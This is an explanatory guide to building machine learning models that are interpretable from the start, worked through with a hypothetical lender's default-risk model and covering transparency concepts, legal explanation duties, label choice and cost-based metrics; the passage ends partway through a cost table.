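# Designing machine learning models for interpretability from the outset

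## What it means to design a model to be understood

A predictive model is a procedure, learned from past data, that uses the facts of a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a scan shows a tumour. Designing such a model for interpretability means choosing its data, form and presentation so that the people who rely on it, check it or are affected by its results can follow how it reaches its outputs. The usual alternative is to train whichever model predicts best and then try to explain it.

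### A lender and its model

A hypothetical lender has records of 10,000 past loan applications, of which 1,000 ended in default, meaning that the borrower stopped repaying. Each record lists the applicant's income, debts, missed payments in the past year and years in their present job. These are the inputs (often called "features"), and the recorded outcome, default or no default, is the label. A training algorithm searches the records for a rule that links inputs to labels, and that rule is the model. For a new applicant, the model returns a predicted risk of default, such as 14%.

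The lender should train the model on only some of its 10,000 records, perhaps 8,000 that include 800 defaults, and hold back the other 2,000 as test data. A model can fit its training data by learning patterns that occur there by chance, so only cases outside the training data show how well it will do on new applicants. The lender also needs a decision threshold to turn a predicted risk into a decision, such as refusing anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her is asking about both the model and the threshold.

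A model can do well on test data and still be unsound. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what training optimises, which is predictive performance on such data, and what matters once the model is in use. The later magazine version of the paper gives the example of a collection of images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A classifier may label every orange object a basketball and still score well on held-out images from the same collection. The lender could have the same problem. Suppose a factory closure some years ago caused a run of defaults at one branch. A model might attach high risk to that branch's code, and test data from the same years would support this, but today's applicants at the branch would be rated as risky because of a closure that is long over. Someone who can read the model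 can spot the branch code and object to its use.

### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

One way to get a readable model is to train a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. The lender's might come out like this:

| Missed payments in past year | Debts above 40% of income | Training records | Defaults | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | (no second question) | 6,400 | 384 | 6% |
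| Two or more | No | 960 | 192 | 20% |
| Two or more | Yes | 640 | 224 | 35% |

That table is the whole model. It is interpretable in the sense that matters to a builder, because its own structure lets its intended readers follow how inputs lead to an output.

The lender could instead train several hundred large trees and average their outputs, or train a neural network. Either would be a black box, which Rudin (2019) defines as a model that is proprietary or too complex for any human to comprehend. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) reprints this definition in its appendix. By this definition, even the three-line tree would be a black box to applicants if the lender kept it secret.

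To explain a black box, the lender has to apply a separate method to the trained model, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. In Rudin's credit example, an explanation might be that the black box predicts a higher risk of default on a new loan for people who are behind on their current credit. That may be a fair summary, but it is not how the black box computes its predictions. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish two sources of error. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. The second kind of error hardly arises for the short tree, because the description and the model are the same object, but for a black box it can be large and hard to notice. Lipton warns that explanations developers optimise to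 satisfy people can be plausible but misleading.

Post-hoc methods still have the advantage of leaving the model's predictions unchanged. Murdoch and colleagues think they are most useful where the underlying relationship is so complex that only an intricate model predicts acceptably. Researchers disagree about how often that is true, and so about how much accuracy a lender would give up by using a decision tree.

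An explanation can also cover either the whole model, as the table above does, or a single prediction, as in "you missed three payments and your debts are 45% of your income, so the predicted risk is 35%". For the tree, the explanation of a single prediction is a row of the table. For a black box, an explanation of one prediction can fail to describe how the model behaves elsewhere. Lipton gives the example of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive. The map may look very different after a change to a single pixel. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues more broadly that most of the methods then available give, at best, explanations that are reliable locally but misleading about the model as a whole. An explanation of her own case may satisfy an applicant, but an auditor who wants to know whether the lender treats older applicants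 worse cannot find out from a handful of such explanations.

### The words themselves

Authors do not agree on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. The appendix by Zschech and colleagues collects conflicting definitions from 13 works. Miller equates the two terms. Rudin reserves "explainable" for fitting a second model to a black box. For Broniatowski, explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and its users' goals, which is nearly the reverse of Rudin's usage.

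Researchers still disagree about how interpretability relates to explainability. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) finds that some authors treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, some treat explainability as a prerequisite for interpretability, and others use the words interchangeably. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) instead ties interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to the link between that structure and what the field already knows. By this definition, the tree is interpretable to a loan officer who can work through it, but explaining why debts above 40% of income should matter takes knowledge of household finance that the tree doesn't contain.

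When a vendor calls a product "explainable", it may mean that people can read the model's structure directly, or only that the product comes with a post-hoc explanation method, so buyers need to ask which is meant.

### Three kinds of transparency

The claim that a reader can follow a model is too vague to check. Lipton divides this kind of transparency into three properties, which concern the entire model, its parts and the algorithm that trained it.

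A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. The lender's tree easily meets this standard. Whether a model is simulatable depends more on its size than its type. Lipton denies that trees, rule lists or linear models (weighted sums of inputs) are interpretable by nature, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the computation behind a prediction. The two can differ because a tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 end points, yet any one applicant passes through only ten questions, so an officer could work out a single prediction by hand without grasping the whole tree.

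Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation make sense separately. Suppose the lender fits a weighted sum of 60 inputs. Nobody can hold the whole sum in mind, but each weight has a plain meaning, such as how much one more missed payment raises the score. The model is not decomposable if the inputs themselves are obscure, such as a "factor 17" distilled from hundreds of account movements. Even a clear weight can mislead, because it depends on which other inputs the model includes. Lipton points out that the weight linking flu risk to vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

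Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new data. This would reassure a lender that retrains its model every month without close supervision. The procedures that train deep neural networks work well in practice, but Lipton wrote in 2016 that they had no such guarantee.

Later papers have adopted these terms but changed them slightly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the properties as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This nesting doesn't always seem to hold. A sum of three inputs named "factor 17", "factor 22" and "factor 40" is simulatable, because a person can compute it by hand in seconds, but it isn't decomposable, because its parts mean nothing to that person. *Interpretable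 ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps the three names but applies "algorithmic transparency" to the computation from input to output, whereas Lipton applied it to the training. Anyone who claims that a model is interpretable should therefore still follow Lipton's advice and state in which sense.

### Understood by whom, and for what

"Reasonable time" and "makes sense" already imply a person. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, build that person into a formal definition. Write m for the model, h for the user's own reasoning, and τ for a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

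τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

In the lender's case, an officer can translate the model's output for an applicant into words ("high risk"), or translate the applicant's record into words ("several missed payments, heavy debts") and reason from there. The model is fully interpretable to that officer if both routes lead to the same answer for every possible applicant, and partly interpretable if they agree only for some. The translation into words, h, would be different for an applicant who has never read a credit file, so the model might be more or less interpretable to them than to the officer.

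The definition also shows why structure matters. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,048,576 possible applicants, over a hundred times the number of records the lender has, and nobody can check agreement on each one. If the output depends on only three of those inputs, there are eight combinations to check. Barbiero and colleagues make the general point that checking becomes manageable if a small set of meaningful variables carries all the information relevant to the outcome.

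Readers want different things from a model, so agreement between model and reader is not enough. Murdoch and colleagues contrast a doctor diagnosing one patient with an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. Both might study the same model, but an explanation that helps one could be useless to the other. Zhong describes a refused loan applicant who wants to know why she was refused, whether the decision was fair, and what she could change. The lender's risk manager is more likely to ask whether the model will still work well next year. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) therefore urges researchers to name the audience for their work and the decisions it should support, advice that also applies to lenders.

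A correct explanation can be misunderstood when readers attach different meanings to the same word. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) gives the example of "matrix", which means a table of numbers to an engineer and the surroundings of a cell to a biologist. Similarly, "default" means a borrower's failure to repay to a lender, but to a programmer at the same company it also means the value a field takes when nobody fills it in.

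### Google's list of practices

The interpretability part of Google's *Responsible AI practices* is one of the more compact statements of the whole task. It has seven headings, given here with a version of each for the lender.

| Heading | What Google recommends | For the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the options | Work out with domain experts how much interpretability the model needs and why; find out whether the data and the model are open to inspection and change | Ask loan officers what they must be able to check |
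| Treat interpretability as part of the user experience | Test assumptions about users' needs with users; let them vary inputs and watch the output | Let an officer alter the debt figure and see the new risk |
| Design the model to be interpretable | Use the fewest inputs and the simplest model that meet the performance goals; build in expert knowledge | Rule out any model in which an extra missed payment lowers the risk |
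| Match metrics to the end task | Reflect the benefits and risks of the particular setting | Weigh a default against the loss of a good customer |
| Understand the trained model | Analyse sensitivity to inputs, for different subsets of cases | See whether income counts differently for younger applicants |
| Communicate explanations | Suit them to the user; do not imply causes where there are none | Tell a refused applicant which facts counted |
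| Test | Test components and the whole system; watch for changes in the inputs | Compare this month's applicants with the training data |

The list has existed since at least January 2019, when a blog post, *Google on Responsible AI Practices* (2019), drew comments on the advice. Google has evidently revised it since, because the undated current text refers to generative AI. The list's strength is its coverage, which runs from before training to after launch and includes a warning that too much transparency can invite abuse. In credit scoring, for example, Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio simply by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before.

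But this is a company's advice, and Google mostly offers it without evidence. The page gives short examples and ends with links to Google's own tools and papers, but it does not cite studies for each item. Some items hardly need them. It is close to common sense, for example, that a lender should train its model with the errors it cares about in mind. Other items are claims about people, such as the claim that users form a clearer picture of a system when they understand its parts, and only experiments with users can settle those. At least one passage looks too hopeful. Google writes that, with responsible design, developers can trace a model's millions or billions of values back to the training data or to the model's "attention" (the weights by which some neural networks combine parts of their input) and so find the bug behind a faulty decision. Gambhir and colleagues consider it unclear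 how faithfully attention patterns reflect the underlying computation. Each item therefore has to be checked against research.

The sequence also needs one change. Google places metrics after model design, but a lender cannot identify "the simplest model that meets your performance goals" before setting those goals. The lender should therefore start by deciding who needs to understand what, then set the outcome to predict and the metrics, and then choose the inputs and limit what the model may learn from them. Only then should it choose a model form and compare its accuracy with that of a black box. After training, it should examine the result, write explanations, try them out on officers and applicants, and test the complete system before launch and for as long as it runs. The lender will rarely complete these steps in a single pass. Murdoch and colleagues describe a loop in which practitioners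 return to the model, the data or the problem itself when an analysis is unsatisfactory. If officers cannot follow the finished tree, for example, the cause may be an input the lender chose months earlier.

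## Deciding who needs to understand what

Before training a model, the lender should write down what people must be able to learn from it and how to check that they can. Each requirement should name a reader, the question that reader must answer, and the action that depends on the answer. "The model must be interpretable" is too vague because it includes none of these.

### Readers, questions and actions

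The lender has at least four kinds of reader.

| Reader | Question | Action that depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Does the model rely on an accident of old data, such as the closed factory? | Remove the input or correct the data, then retrain |
| Loan officer | Which facts put this applicant over the threshold, and do I know something the model doesn't? | Accept the result or refer the case to a senior colleague |
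| Refused applicant | Which of my details counted, are they right, and what would have changed the result? | Correct the record, contest the refusal or apply again later |
| Auditor | Does the model treat some applicants worse without a sound reason, and do the refusal letters match its calculations? | Clear the model, demand changes or stop its use |

Developers and auditors mostly ask about the model as a whole, while officers and applicants ask about one case. They also have very different amounts of time and training. An auditor may have two weeks and a degree in statistics, an officer has a few minutes between appointments, and an applicant has only a letter to go on. A single requirement written for "users" would therefore probably not meet everyone's needs.

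### When nobody would act on the answer

In their review of machine learning in physics, Gambhir and colleagues use the term "intervention planning" for deciding in advance what people will do with an interpretation. If no later decision would follow from it, they advise the team to question whether it needs interpretability. One of their examples is a fast model that physicists train to replace a slow simulation. Physicists can largely do without seeing how the model works inside, provided that its results match the simulation's and they know where it stops being reliable. The lender may have models like this too. If it forecasts next week's phone calls to staff its call centre, the manager can compare each forecast with the calls that came in, and probably nobody needs to follow the calculation.

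Asking the same question shortens the list of demands on the credit model. Suppose a board member requests a monthly chart that ranks the inputs by importance. If the board wouldn't act on any ranking, the lender can leave the chart out. Or suppose an officer notices that a clerk typed three missed payments instead of one. She only has to correct the entry and run the model again, which she could do even if the model were a black box. She does need to understand the prediction when she knows something that isn't in the record, for example that the applicant missed his payments during a hospital stay and has since caught up. That information matters only if the missed payments put him over the threshold.

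Gambhir and colleagues also want the plan written before anyone sees the results, because people can find a story for almost any result. Suppose the lender's developers find that predicted risk falls with years in the present job. They may say that settled workers repay their loans. If the risk had risen, they might have said that people who change jobs often are moving to better pay. If they write beforehand that they will check the data if risk rises, that result can count against the model. Gambhir and colleagues compare this to blinded analysis, in which experimenters settle their method before looking at the answer. They add that a model that relies on the expected inputs is only consistent with what people already believed, and could still be wrong.

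This planning also includes asking what the model is for. Particle physicists often push for the highest possible accuracy in classifying "jets", the sprays of particles from a collision, usually as a step towards measuring some physical quantity. Gambhir and colleagues report that much of the extra accuracy disappears by the final measurement. Similarly, the lender trains a model to predict risk but uses it to make decisions. If better risk predictions don't move any applicant across the threshold, they don't change any decisions, so they would be a poor reason to accept a model that officers can't follow.

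All this advice comes from a review, and Gambhir and colleagues do not compare teams that planned their interventions with teams that did not. For a lender, though, planning them takes about an hour's discussion and will probably shorten the list of things to build.

### What the data and the model allow

Google's list of practices includes several planning questions about the data and model. The answers limit what the lender can promise its readers.

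Designers first have to settle how much detail each reader needs, which should depend on what the reader will do with it. The officer with the hospital case needs to know which facts were decisive, but not their exact weights. An auditor who checks refusal letters against the model needs the full calculation. Demanding more detail than a reader needs may rule out models that would have served that reader well.

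The lender must then find out whether it can inspect its data and add to it. Suppose only 150 of its 10,000 records concern self-employed applicants (this figure, like all the lender's figures, is invented). If the archives hold more such cases, the lender can collect them. If they don't, it may be wiser to send self-employed applicants straight to an officer than to promise them reasons based on so few examples. Bought-in data can make even a simple-looking tree hard to explain. If the tree first checks whether an outside agency's credit score exceeds 600, the lender cannot tell a refused applicant what went into that score.

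The lender's options also depend on whether it can design a new model or has already committed to an existing one. If the existing model is a black box, the lender can only explain its predictions post hoc or replace it, and should know this before promising anyone the actual reasons for a decision. If the model comes from a vendor, the lender should ask before signing the contract, when it has far more bargaining power, whether its staff will have access to the internals or will only be able to submit applications and get predictions back.

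Because people can misuse what it discloses, the lender may decide to show its officers more than it shows the public, within legal limits.

### What practitioners report about starting late

The most detailed evidence on how companies handle these matters comes from *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020). The researchers interviewed 22 people at 20 companies in fields including banking, healthcare, transport and social media. Seventeen were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the others were software engineers, product managers and a user-experience researcher. The interviews averaged 52 minutes. The researchers recorded and transcribed them, then sorted the passages into themes over several rounds.

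They found three roles in the work. Model builders design and train the model. Model breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, know the subject, the product or the law well enough to find fault with the model. Model consumers use its output and are often employees of the same company. One person may fill several roles. The scheme has no separate role for someone like the refused applicant, so the lender has reason to list her explicitly.

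Interviewees said interpretability work began before any model existed, mainly in the choice of inputs, which one consultant called the first step towards an interpretable model. Interviewees in finance said they brought in business analysts early to help define the inputs for credit models. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors together wrote a "model white paper" that explained what each input meant and why using it carried no legal risk. A data engineer at a large bank said that designing inputs with the compliance team made it easier to win that team's trust during model validation.

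Doctors told one hospital data scientist that they always looked at the same five things, so a ranked list of 200 inputs didn't help them, and neither did a top ten that they couldn't act on. The team needed several discussions to find the right set of inputs. In lending, a data scientist reported that sales representatives were often more curious than customers about why the company had refused a loan. The head of AI at another bank explained that representatives want to grant more loans, so they look for explanations that suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. A lender that planned only for applicants' questions would overlook its representatives' interest in explanations and the risk that they might use them to coach applicants to get past the model.

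Many interviewees said that when teams left interpretability until late, problems surfaced after the model was in use. By then the problems were hard to trace, because the fault might lie in the model, its input data or the surrounding software. One engineer said that a rerun over two years of data could take several days just to produce results.

These accounts support starting early, but they don't measure how much it helps. Hong and colleagues recruited through acquaintances and referrals, and sought out people who had dealt with interpretability or had to explain their models to others, so the sample probably leans towards people who think it worthwhile. Nobody compared similar projects that started this work early and late. Some of the late problems, such as a change in customers' behaviour or a bug in a data feed, would have arisen however well the team had planned. Since most interviewees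 were builders, the study mainly records what builders believe doctors and bank staff need. The safest conclusion is that the lender should talk to its officers and auditors before choosing inputs, and expect to revise the requirement afterwards. One doctor who builds models, for example, described feedback meetings about every three weeks.

### What the law requires

Some requirements are not the lender's to choose. Suppose it lends in both the European Union and the United States.

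The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk. The agency told her little more than that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the score the agency disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

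The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the agency used, so that she can contest the result. A company must explain even a complex calculation, but it cannot just hand over a complex formula or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. The lender can easily read such statements from its tree. An applicant with three missed payments and debts at 45% of income has a predicted risk of 35%. If the debts had been 40% of income or less, the predicted risk would have been 20%, below the 25% threshold.

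A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access because a trade secret is at stake.

The judgment does not require a lender to use an interpretable model. But the words "actually applied" seem to create a risk for anyone who relies on post-hoc explanations, because such explanations may not match the calculation.

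The right applies at least to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a lender cannot safely assume that having an officer sign each refusal exempts it. As the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with someone. That case concerned a score passed from one company to another, but a lender whose officers nearly always follow the model could face a similar argument.

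The EU's AI Act adds two duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used to assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions and to make the system's operation transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of the output, so it reaches cases that the GDPR right may miss. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

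The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in July 2026, delayed the application of Article 13 to credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It neither changed nor delayed Article 86, so on a literal reading that article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. Whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 before then is open to argument, and a cautious lender would act as if she could.

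Systems already in use before December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies against relying too heavily on an early launch. It also reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, an officer's involvement would not by itself stop a system from being high-risk. The amended Act also requires written agreements with suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems, which gives the lender another reason to settle access to a vendor's model in the contract.

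In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, either with the refusal or on request. This applies whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, telling applicants that they failed to reach the lender's qualifying score does not count as a reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued two circulars on lenders' use of complex models but withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The first, issued in 2022, warned that a lender might break the law by using a model so complex that the lender could not state why it had refused someone credit, as Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) reported. The second (CFPB, 2023) added that lenders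 could not pick reasons from the bureau's sample checklist unless those reasons accurately and specifically identified the real ones. For example, a lender whose model refused someone over missed payments could not tick "length of employment" just because it was the closest option.

The law still applies even though the CFPB has withdrawn its interpretation of it. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) points out that federal and state enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits will continue to shape what lenders must do. A lender that can state the real reasons for its decisions already satisfies the old circulars, so it has little to gain from designing a model to take advantage of their withdrawal.

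### A requirement for the lender

The lender can now fill in a page. The pass marks on it are invented, and a real lender would set them based on how much harm a failure could do.

**Requirement for the personal loan model**

*Use.* The model predicts the risk of default. An officer sees the prediction, the threshold and the applicant's record, and makes the decision.

| Reader and purpose | What must be possible | Test before launch and pass mark | If the model fails |
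|---|---|---|---|
| Officer, deciding whether to refer a refusal | Name the facts that put an applicant over the threshold, within three minutes and without help | Ten officers who took no part in the design judge 20 past refusals each; at least 180 of the 200 answers are correct | Use fewer inputs or a simpler model, then retest with new cases |
| Refused applicant, deciding whether to correct, contest or reapply | Learn from the letter which facts counted and one change that would have led to approval | An auditor recalculates 100 trial letters and all match the model; of 20 readers with no lending experience, at least 16 can state the facts and the change | Do not launch if any letter is wrong; rewrite the letter if readers misunderstand it |
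| Developer, deciding whether to remove an input | Find a rule that has no sound basis | Five analysts from outside the project each receive a copy of the model with one faulty rule planted in it; at least four find it within an hour | Simplify the structure and document the inputs better |
| Auditor, deciding whether the model may stay in use | Reproduce any past decision and its reasons from stored records | The auditor draws 50 trial decisions at random and reproduces all 50 | Delay launch until the records are complete |

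Every input has a written record of what it means, where it comes from and why it should be relevant to repayment. Officers and the compliance team approve these records before training. The lender buys an outside score only if the seller discloses its inputs and lets the auditor examine how it is calculated.

Officers, auditors and the authorities may see the whole model. Applicants receive the reasons for the decisions on their own applications. The lender does not publish the model.

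The letter must comply with the GDPR and Regulation B from the first day of use. The instructions for officers must comply with Article 13 of the AI Act by 2 December 2027, even if launching the model early would exempt it.

The head of lending signs the page before training begins. Anyone who wants to change a pass mark after seeing a test result must give a written reason, and the auditor must agree.

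The officers' test already narrows the choice of model. The three-row tree described at the start would almost certainly pass. An average of several hundred trees would pass only if an added explanation let officers identify the decisive facts correctly. The auditor's check of the letters would then show whether that explanation matched the model. Before the lender can train anything, it still has to add to the page a definition of "default" and how accurate the predictions must be.

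## Choosing the outcome and the metrics

The lender has to define "default" before it chooses a model, because training only makes a model good at predicting its label. If the label differs from what the lender cares about, an officer can follow every step of the calculation and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### When cost stood in for illness

The best-documented example comes from American healthcare, where many health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms.

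The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the next. The hospital in the study treated that prediction as a measure of need. It automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers compared patients with the same score, using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the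 Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Yet the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so a check of predicted against actual costs would have found little wrong. The problem was using spending to measure illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

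To see how much the label mattered, they trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
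| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with a label that combined cost and health, without changing the rest of the model, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

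The 46.5% figure is less certain than the others because it comes from a simulation at one hospital and measures need by the number of diagnosed conditions. People who see doctors less often may have fewer diagnoses. But the national data make it unlikely that the bias was limited to that hospital.

Human review hardly raised the share of Black patients in the programme. The share was 19.2% among those who joined, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random from those with similar scores.

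An interpretable model could have had the same fault. A short decision tree for cost would have been right about cost at every leaf, and a doctor could have read the whole tree without noticing that it ranked patients by spending. Ordinary checks on the label might also have missed the fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Someone has to ask what the label stands for, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes that question at the design stage. Software can help compare candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of three outcomes in health-cost data from only 1,024 patients. The method can compare only recorded outcomes.

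### What the lender should count as a default

Google advises developers who use one label as a proxy for another to ask when the difference between them causes problems. The lender ultimately cares about losing money. Suppose its database records a default when a branch passes a loan to debt collectors. One branch does this after a single missed instalment, while another phones the borrower and agrees a payment holiday. The label would then depend partly on how branch managers handle missed payments.

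A better definition might be "a payment at least 90 days overdue within 24 months of the start of the loan", which the lender can calculate from payment records in the same way for every branch. But loans less than two years old may not have a label yet, and a borrower who stops paying in month 2 counts the same as one who stops in month 20, although the lender loses far more on the first. The lender also has outcomes only for people it accepted, so it can learn little from its records about the sort of applicant it has always turned away.

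A poor label also affects which inputs are worth including. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that when the recorded outcome contains systematic error, which they call "label bias", an extra input can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the true outcome worse. Their main example uses arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for this person, and so wrongly suggest more crime.

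The lender's strict branch would produce the same effect. If two applicants each have one past loan that went to collectors, the one from the strict branch is probably the safer borrower, but a model that uses the branch code would rate him as the greater risk. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out an input that enters the prediction linearly helps if, with the other inputs held constant, its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs. Developers can seldom observe the true outcome, so they usually have to judge the second correlation from what they know about how the records were produced. If the errors in the label are purely random, adding inputs generally helps.

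### What each metric measures

With a label settled, the lender can compare models. Suppose it has two candidates and tries both on its 2,000 test records. These are past loans, so it knows which of the people a model would refuse went on to repay. Multiplied by five, to give figures for 10,000 applicants, the (invented) results are:

| | Defaulters refused | Good customers refused | Defaulters approved | Good customers approved |
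|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 100 | 800 | 8,900 |
| Model B | 750 | 1,750 | 250 | 7,250 |

Several common metrics come straight from these counts, and each answers a different question.

| Metric | Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all decisions is correct? | 91% | 80% |
| Recall (or sensitivity) | What share of defaulters does the model catch? | 20% | 75% |
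| False-alarm rate | What share of good customers does it refuse? | 1.1% | 19.4% |
| Precision | What share of the people it refuses would have defaulted? | 67% | 30% |

Model A is more accurate, but approving every applicant would be 90% accurate, since nine in ten repay. When one outcome is rare, a rule that never predicts it can still have high accuracy.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why it helps to read several metrics together. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an independent check on 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, had a false-alarm rate of 17%, and was right in 12% of its alerts. Those figures imply that sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays. A program that never raised an alert would have caught no cases but been about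 93% accurate, compared with roughly 80% for the model.

Two further measures use the predicted risks directly, without a threshold. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen good customer. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The three-row tree from the start has an AUC of 0.69 on its training records, counting ties as half. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match actual default rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the applicants with a predicted risk of 20% default.

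A model can rank people perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUC, even though a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then appear to need no major surgery.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, a 2025 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, assesses 32 measures against two criteria. The first is that the measure is "proper", meaning that on average no wrong set of risks can score better than the true ones. The second is that it either measures only statistical performance or correctly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria. Only the F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall, fails both, partly because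 it ignores the cases that a model correctly classifies as negative. Accuracy is improper at any threshold other than 50%.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose a missed default costs the lender 5,000 and a wrongly refused customer costs it 500 in lost profit. Write C_FN for the cost of a missed default (a false negative), C_FP for the cost of a wrong refusal (a false positive), and p for an applicant's risk of default. Approving the applicant has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. The lender should refuse when

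p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

With the lender's costs, the threshold is 500 / 5,500, or 9.1%. It would be 50% if the two errors cost the same, so a lender that maximises accuracy in effect treats a lost customer as being as costly as a lost loan. The 25% threshold in the earlier examples would suit a lender for which a missed default costs three times as much as a wrong refusal.

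The tree's risks are 6%, 20% and 35%, so with the threshold lowered to 9.1%, the lender would refuse everyone with two or more missed payments, and the question about debts would no longer affect any decision. A letter telling a refused applicant to reduce her debts would be wrong, because she would need fewer missed payments. On the training records, scaled to 10,000 applicants, the change cuts the cost of errors from 3.86 million to 3.14 million without any retraining.

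The two candidates can be costed in the same way.

| | Accuracy | Cost of missed defaults | Cost of wrong refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 90% | 5,000,000 | 0 | 5,000,000 |
| Model A | 91% | 4,000,000 | 50,000 | 4,050,000 |
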